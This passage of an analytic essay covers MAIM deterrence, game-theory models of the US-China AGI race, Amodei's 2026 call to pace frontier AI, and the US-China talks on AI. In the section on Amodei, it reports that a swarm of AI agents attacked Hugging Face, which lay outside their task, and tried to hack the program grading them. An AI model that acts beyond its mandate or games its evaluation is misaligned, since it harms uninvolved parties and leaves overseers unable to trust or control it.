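If inspections lowered the feared chance of a hidden breakthrough from 25 to 10 percent, a government would need to be only 59 percent sure that its rival would wait, rather than 80 percent, to wait itself. Inspections would also help because each government has to guess how frightened the other is. Suppose Washington is 60 percent sure that Beijing will wait. If Washington sees a 10 percent chance of a hidden breakthrough, it waits. At 15 percent, it would need to be about 65 percent sure, so it strikes. If Beijing suspects that Washington is this close to striking, it becomes less confident that Washington will wait.

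Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume of papers commissioned with RAND, considers whether the greatest risk comes from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the ambiguous period makes miscalculation more likely. In the game, ambiguity corresponds to the lower rows of the table. A government could reach those rows years before anyone was close to superintelligence, because it could not rule out that someone was. The hair trigger could therefore matter well before the last months.

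Transparency calms a rival only when it shows that the other side is not close to success. Suppose inspectors reported that a Chinese recursion was weeks from success. The feared chance would rise above one third, and the United States would strike no matter how sure it was that China did not plan to attack American datacenters. Hendrycks and Khoja would call this strike justified, and it would at least rest on good evidence. But avoiding it would take an agreement about when a project has to stop, because inspection alone would only show Washington that time was short.

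A secure second strike instead raises the payoff for being struck while waiting from 0 to 1, because a country whose submarines survive an attack can hit back as if both had struck together. Waiting is then better for any *p* above zero. MAIM offers no such protection against a rival that has already finished.

The game also leaves out the lower steps of the escalation ladder, where a government could sabotage a training run without launching a missile. Those steps would make a mistaken attack less damaging but also easier to start, since an official who would never recommend bombing a datacenter on weak evidence might approve a secret intrusion on the same evidence.

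Some critics say that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. They argue that MAD was stable because retaliation was certain and ruinous, whereas sabotage is uncertain and only delays a project. Because superintelligence might bring an enormous, perhaps infinite, benefit, they say, a government would do best to pursue it whatever its rival did. But if racing is always the best choice, then both countries racing is itself an equilibrium, though a bad one. The argument also depends heavily on the benefit being infinite, since any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, outweighs every finite loss. A government that believed in such a benefit would have ignored the threat of nuclear retaliation too. With finite payoffs like those above, mutual waiting is an equilibrium as long as peace is worth more than a successful strike. The critics are right that the bigger the prize a government imagines,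 the more reliable sabotage has to be.

### Models of the race

The waiting game assumes that both countries prefer peace. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when two rivals would prefer restraint. In their model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which gains speed by giving less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting the technology afterwards. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

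A country that accelerates while its rival does not improves its expected reward by

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

If this gain is larger than *c*, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is an equilibrium for both countries to hold back, but also for both to accelerate, as in the waiting game.

With invented numbers, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 20 percent, so that the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the shared cost is 10, both countries race. If it is 30, they can both hold back, but each should do so only if the chance that its rival will hold back exceeds the gain divided by the cost, which is 24/30, or 80 percent. The race is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still be hard to escape because each country needs that much confidence in the other.

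Abraham and colleagues do not model sabotage, but a threat of sabotage would fairly clearly make acceleration less likely to succeed, which moves *x* toward one half. If the slower country's chance rose from 20 to 40 percent, the gain from accelerating would drop from 24 to 8, and even a shared cost of 10 would make mutual restraint an equilibrium. This is the calming effect MAIM is meant to have. The model cannot represent a mistaken attack, because it assumes both countries have the same complete information. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change, and it is the one that matters most to the hair-trigger argument.

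They also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Restraint can then last if it benefits each country more than mutual racing would in the interim and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. A country that detects cheating can punish it by accelerating from then on. When AGI looks close, the interim benefits matter less and this deterrence weakens, as it did in RAND's model of an agreement on AGI.

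Kluth thinks even the prisoner's dilemma may be too optimistic, since players who meet repeatedly can reach stability, as the superpowers did. He prefers the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and both crash if neither swerves. He also cites Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but either can raise the risk of an accident.

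Abraham and colleagues considered Chicken but found it unrealistic in their model, because it would require, among other things, the country moving at the baseline pace to be more likely to finish first. But they assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger beyond the first, and they note that a different assumption would change the game. If two reckless projects are much more dangerous than one, the best response to a racing rival may be to let it win, and the game becomes Chicken. Either way, a crisis over sabotage looks more like Kluth's picture, because each government wants the other to abandon its project and both fear the war that might follow if neither gives way.

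Mutual vulnerability could also encourage developers to rush. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the advantage of being first pushes governments to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the rival can deploy its own, even when both understand the danger. The threat of sabotage could increase this pressure, because a developer that expects an attack has a reason to skip safety tests and finish sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja want threats to steer developers toward slower and safer methods, but a developer that thought it could finish before the attack might speed up instead.

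In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game that includes sabotage. In the model, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. He then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

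Sabotage happens in the equilibrium of Root's game, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the fear of sabotage will stop both countries from racing, so that nobody has to carry it out. The tabletop players who sabotaged each other's projects and kept going behaved much like those in his model. His finding about repeated play is also in some tension with that of Abraham and colleagues, who found that repetition could help sustain restraint, perhaps because their players cannot attack each other.

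Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude more hopefully in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Whether Root or Martin and Kelly are right depends on how officials in Washington and Beijing actually value victory, defeat and a shared catastrophe, which mathematics cannot determine.

### How the situation looks from Beijing

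The argument for MAIM depends on both governments seeing roughly the same danger. If only Washington believed that superintelligence would bring total dominance, Beijing would see American threats of sabotage as aggression and demands for inspections as spying. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. They may be right, but they cite no Chinese analysts to support this.

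Others are less sure. Delaney thinks that Chinese awareness of the stakes will grow as AI's effects become visible, but that the Chinese establishment may still struggle to take such futuristic speculation seriously. Abecassis, at MIRI, thinks any theory of deterrence for AI should take more account of how China differs in perception, culture, values and tolerance for risk.

A 2026 proposal from a Chinese scholar approaches the subject differently, although it is not a response to MAIM. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University takes part in a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he proposed red lines to stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposed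 a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

Jiang worries about a war that starts by accident, which brings him closer to Rehman and colleagues than to Hendrycks. He also proposed protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, which would be hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's suggestion of disabling the power plant beside a datacenter. But a hotline would be useful under MAIM, because a government could use it to explain that a cyberattack was a limited warning.

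His most relevant proposal may be a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He worries that the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The red line around an intelligence recursion has the same weakness, since it separates AI research that people direct from research they do not. If the United States and China meant different things by human direction, each could honestly say it had not crossed the line while the other thought it had.

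The other statement came from Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. The Straits Times reports that he described AI as moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. He was describing AI as a better weapon, which China could answer by building its own. His remarks don't show what his ministry thinks about superintelligence, but a government that saw AI only as a better weapon would have a reason to hurry and no particular reason to fear a recursion.

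In the waiting game, such a government would start in the top row because it would not fear a hidden breakthrough, and it would wait as long as it thought the United States was more likely than not to wait too. An American announcement that it was preparing to sabotage Chinese projects would lower that confidence. Hendrycks and Khoja want Washington to explain exactly which projects would be at risk, but that would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials could tell those projects from their ordinary ones and believed the Americans could too.

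## Did the proposals bring the two camps closer?

By December 2026, *Superintelligence Strategy* had been out for 21 months. If it had brought hawks and advocates of cooperation closer, there should have been signs, such as named people changing position, the camps coming to want the same policies or use the same words in the same sense, or governments acting on the idea. Any of these could also have happened without the paper. During 2026, for example, AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, which would have made many people more cautious whether or not they had heard of MAIM.

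### What the authors did next

Schmidt and Wang made a real concession by signing the paper, but their later actions are better evidence of how much it committed them to.

In June 2025, three months after warning governments that a bid for superintelligence would invite sabotage, Wang left Scale AI for Meta to lead its AI work in a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, which was trying to build superintelligence. The move did not clearly contradict the paper, which warned states against using superintelligence to dominate one another but did not object to commercial competition. Under MAIM, restraint comes from other people's threats, so supporters need not hold back until somebody makes one. Because Wang could sign the paper and still race to build superintelligence, his signature is weak evidence that hawks had committed themselves to restraint, and it gave officials in Beijing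 little reason to feel reassured.

Schmidt returned to the theme of winning the race. Hendrycks defended MAIM longest, and by September 2026 he was also criticizing utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximize total well-being, whoever enjoys it. Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Suicidal Compassion* that they imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. If he is right, MAIM has a problem that its critics mostly overlooked. Deterrence works on people who mind losing what the threat would destroy, and a developer who would gamble with human survival may not mind. The threat would have to work through a government that could overrule the developer.

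### Amodei's change of mind

The best-documented change of position came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had proposed the entente of democracies in 2024. Anthropic took much the same line in a later paper on two scenarios for 2028, writing that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. Then, in September 2026, Amodei called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly.

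Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

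He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models now show the faults that researchers need to understand, and he thought an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

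Amodei changed his position because of evidence about loss of control, which had always been the cooperators' argument. The most vivid evidence was an accident at a competitor. Neither of his reasons involved sabotage.

Other hawks did not follow him. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, replied that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. He saw their requests for government help as requests for protection from competitors, Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports. Amodei answered that rivals who agree to slow down together could be breaking competition law, so they need at least a legal waiver.

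### Spending a lead on caution

Amodei's essay is a second attempt at a bridge. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as some banks do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
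- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed.

The part meant for hawks was the call by Anthropic's CEO for democracies to keep their lead over China as large as possible in the meantime, "to give us the breathing room we need", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. To protect that lead, he backed controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

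None of these measures involves threatening to attack a datacenter. A government can risk developing AI slowly under MAIM because it could stop a rival that went fast, and under Amodei's plan because the rival is behind.

A simple calculation shows how much time a lead can buy. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead, both countries would normally move at the same pace, and American companies slow to a fraction *s* of that pace while China does not. China draws level after *t* months, where

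*t* = *L* + *s* × *t*

In that time the Americans have done *s* × *t* months' worth of work, so they have gained *t* − *s* × *t* months for safety research, which equals *L*. However gently or sharply they slow down, the time they gain before China catches up equals their initial lead. The six-month lead that Wildeford and Delaney described would give them six months, but Amodei hoped for a year or two. He would therefore need to lengthen the lead, which explains the export controls, or persuade China to slow down too.

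Beijing objected to the essay almost immediately. The Foreign Ministry said that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to CBS News. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls for a slower pace as an effort to assert American dominance.

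Any government in second place would dislike a plan to keep it there, so the objection does not prove that Amodei's concern for safety is insincere. But the objection is accurate about the plan, in which China would stay behind while Americans decided how fast it was safe to develop AI. MAIM would at least give China as much power to stop an American project as the United States had to stop a Chinese one. American hawks found that symmetry hardest to accept. Amodei's plan would require fewer concessions from them and more from Beijing.

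The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related criticism, that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The article applies a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up while it can. The article places Amodei's essay in this category and points out that Subversion ends in the model when the follower grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its chip supply falls. If so, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would do more good than another round of export controls, yet by the article's count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

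Amodei set out four levels of possible agreement with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, which he thought unlikely. Between them is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, modeled on SALT, the arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. This model brings his proposal close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues. The talks led to two agreements, signed together in May 1972. One capped missile launchers, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited missile defenses so that each side stayed exposed to the other's missiles. Amodei's speed limit borrows from the first agreement, while Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from the second. The two were negotiated as a package because a cap on missiles is hard to accept when the other side may be building defenses against them.

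SALT worked partly because satellites could count missile silos. As The New Indian Express points out, nobody can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement from outside, since a datacenter where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. The same problem makes it hard to detect when a country has crossed MAIM's red line.

### How far apart the remaining positions are

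On November 30, Amodei (2026) turned to American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He distinguished everyday uses of AI in research from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, and he thought it would be dangerous for any company to attempt full recursive self-improvement. This is nearly the same as the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to sabotage, so the two proposals converge on the most important line in the debate. But Amodei would have an American agency hold companies back by law, while Hendrycks and colleagues rely on fear of a foreign government.

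His main tool is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, welcomed the idea in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His group estimates that such a rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Even the stricter rule would delay automation by less time than China was thought to be behind.

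Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. One of his models for the deal is MIRI's draft treaty, which provides for the use of force. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while pursuing "various strategies" to slow China down. He does not list these strategies, but sabotage would be an obvious candidate. Amodei, by contrast, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

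Lifland's and Amodei's positions are closer than the Commission's Manhattan Project and Yudkowsky's moratorium. Lifland accepts that the United States might have to race, and Amodei accepts that it should slow down. They disagree about which to try first because they disagree about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland thinks it would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he considers an agreement with China probably necessary. Amodei appears to think a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. MAIM does not settle that dispute, which is about engineering.

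### Policies in common

By the end of 2026, people from both camps supported several of the same policies, including some that *Superintelligence Strategy* had recommended. In most cases, though, their support has an older or more obvious source than the paper.

| Policy | Supporters | Likely source of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping advanced chips from China | Most hawks, Amodei | Hawks wanted this before the MAIM paper |
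| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Amodei, Altman, Lifland | The accidents and faster progress of 2026 |
| Preventing fully autonomous AI research | Hendrycks, Amodei, Lifland | A fear of losing control that the cooperators had long held |
| Human control over military AI | Trump, Xi, American and Chinese experts | The 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons |
| Leaving datacenters open to sabotage | The MAIM authors | The paper itself |

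Neither camp adopted the policy in the last row, which is the one that distinguishes MAIM. This suggests that the paper coincided with the other four agreements more than it influenced them. They would probably have happened in 2025 and 2026 without it.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, without the fear of sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja expected to bring about inspections. An accident had frightened the companies, and they may also have wanted to head off stricter regulation. The evaluators report on American companies to an American public, and the Chinese government has no representative among them. But their work could help a later inspection regime by establishing what an evaluator needs to see.

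### Words in common

MAIM's clearest effect was on what researchers argued about. Abecassis, Arnold, Wildeford and Delaney, and Rehman and colleagues at RAND all wrote direct replies to it, and red lines, escalation and stability are now common terms in much of the debate. RAND would probably have used some of these terms anyway, since Frelinger and Mueller took their ideas directly from the Cold War.

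The two camps shared terms but had not reached agreement by March 2026. That month, in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) still called the debates polarized and tried to turn them toward work on concrete strategies. They argue that humanity needs two interdependent things to benefit from AI: an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own affairs, and a global security architecture that keeps rival powers stable enough for anyone to build such an ecosystem.

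This scheme works as a remedy because each camp already cares about one half of it. An advocate of cooperation who wants humans to stay in charge has to explain what would keep the great powers from fighting in the meantime, and a hawk who wants security has to explain what security is for if people lose control anyway. MAIM is a candidate for the security architecture in this scheme but contributes little to the rest. Because the scheme leaves open what the architecture should be, a hawk could answer that American primacy is the most stable arrangement available, and a cooperator could answer that a treaty is. The two camps would then continue their old argument in a more orderly form.

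A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai responded favorably to the report. It stresses agency and what it calls optionality, meaning humanity's ability to choose its own direction. It shows that some Chinese scholars were willing to discuss the problem in terms that an American defense institute had proposed, but a single commentary is not enough to tell what Chinese officials think.

Governments also came to share a term, but with less meaning attached to it. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Hendrycks and colleagues use the word for something nobody has built yet, while Trump uses it as a new name for AI. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said that Americans had just invented it, according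 to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Diplomats could therefore sign an agreement on superintelligence without having considered an intelligence recursion.

### What the governments did

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". It told agencies to explore whether location features in advanced chips could keep them out of hostile countries, much as the MAIM paper had suggested four months earlier. Other researchers had proposed such features before the paper, so this similarity is also doubtful evidence of its influence. The plan set no limit on how fast American companies could develop AI.

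Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", CBS News reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. Both men accepted MAIM's premise that the winner might gain total dominance, but drew from it the conclusion that Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the paper to prevent. The New Indian Express notes that in the Leuven model, this belief reduces the room for agreement more than any other.

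Yet within two weeks the two governments had agreed to talk. Bessent had proposed the idea to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and Trump and Xi approved it at the White House. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

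Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' announcements. The American statement names the dialogue and the channel, while the Chinese one refers more loosely to continuing to exchange views, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. She classes the agreement with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. She does not consider it arms control, because it restrains neither country's development and has no means of verification or enforcement.

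Such a channel would be useful under MAIM, but neither announcement suggests that it was meant for warnings about sabotage. The whole arrangement is closer to Mazarr's reassurance, but it lacks his central promise not to attack the other side's AI progress.

No American or Chinese official appears to have publicly adopted MAIM. Either government could still have been preparing sabotage, since spy agencies would not announce it. But MAIM depends on a public threat, so it did not exist as a deterrence regime at the end of 2026.

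Experts outside government offered more detailed ideas. According to BOL News, Melanie Sisson of Brookings suggested that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She made the suggestion in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University where Tianjiao Jiang proposed his military hotline. Sisson's rule would let a person order a cyberattack on a datacenter's power supply, so it is compatible with MAIM, unlike Jiang's proposal to protect energy systems. Neither government had formally adopted the proposals.

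Their subject did reach the leaders. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, is vaguer. As Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) summarizes it, Xi said that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The experts may have helped, but the clearest precedent for the agreement is the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons in 2024. The word "involved" is also weak and leaves room for the ambiguity that Jiang had warned about.

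Perry World House had expected progress in roughly this area. It judged that nuclear-armed states were responding to growing risks with deterrence instead of cooperation, but that worry about AI had created some momentum for agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It added that rapid progress in AI is less of an obstacle to such agreements than people assume, because armed forces take years to adopt a new technology. That reasoning holds for military command systems but not for an intelligence recursion, which could happen inside a company without any army adopting the technology.

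In November, the United States and China moved both toward and away from cooperation. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI on the same day that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump then told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum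 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Back in Washington, Trump said that the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super" and that he and Xi would set joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as new for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Together with the September post, it is the largest shift by any hawk in office, if it lasts. KJZZ connects it with a series of domestic technology outages that had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and notes that voters from both parties had just shown that they oppose unchecked datacenter building. Those pressures explain the change better than a theory of sabotage does.

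Some people who work on Chinese AI policy doubt that a joint slowdown is the right thing to ask for. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that the two countries should begin with easier steps, such as sharing cybersecurity practices and keeping AI away from terrorists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested "AI safety in parallel", in which each country keeps advancing AI but reduces its risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Like Katzke and Futerman's argument, this relies on self-interest, but it does not require anyone to stop racing. It needs neither trust nor threats, and it would leave the handling of an intelligence recursion to whichever government reached it first.

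Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. When Trump announced the joint guardrails, he gave no date for negotiating them.
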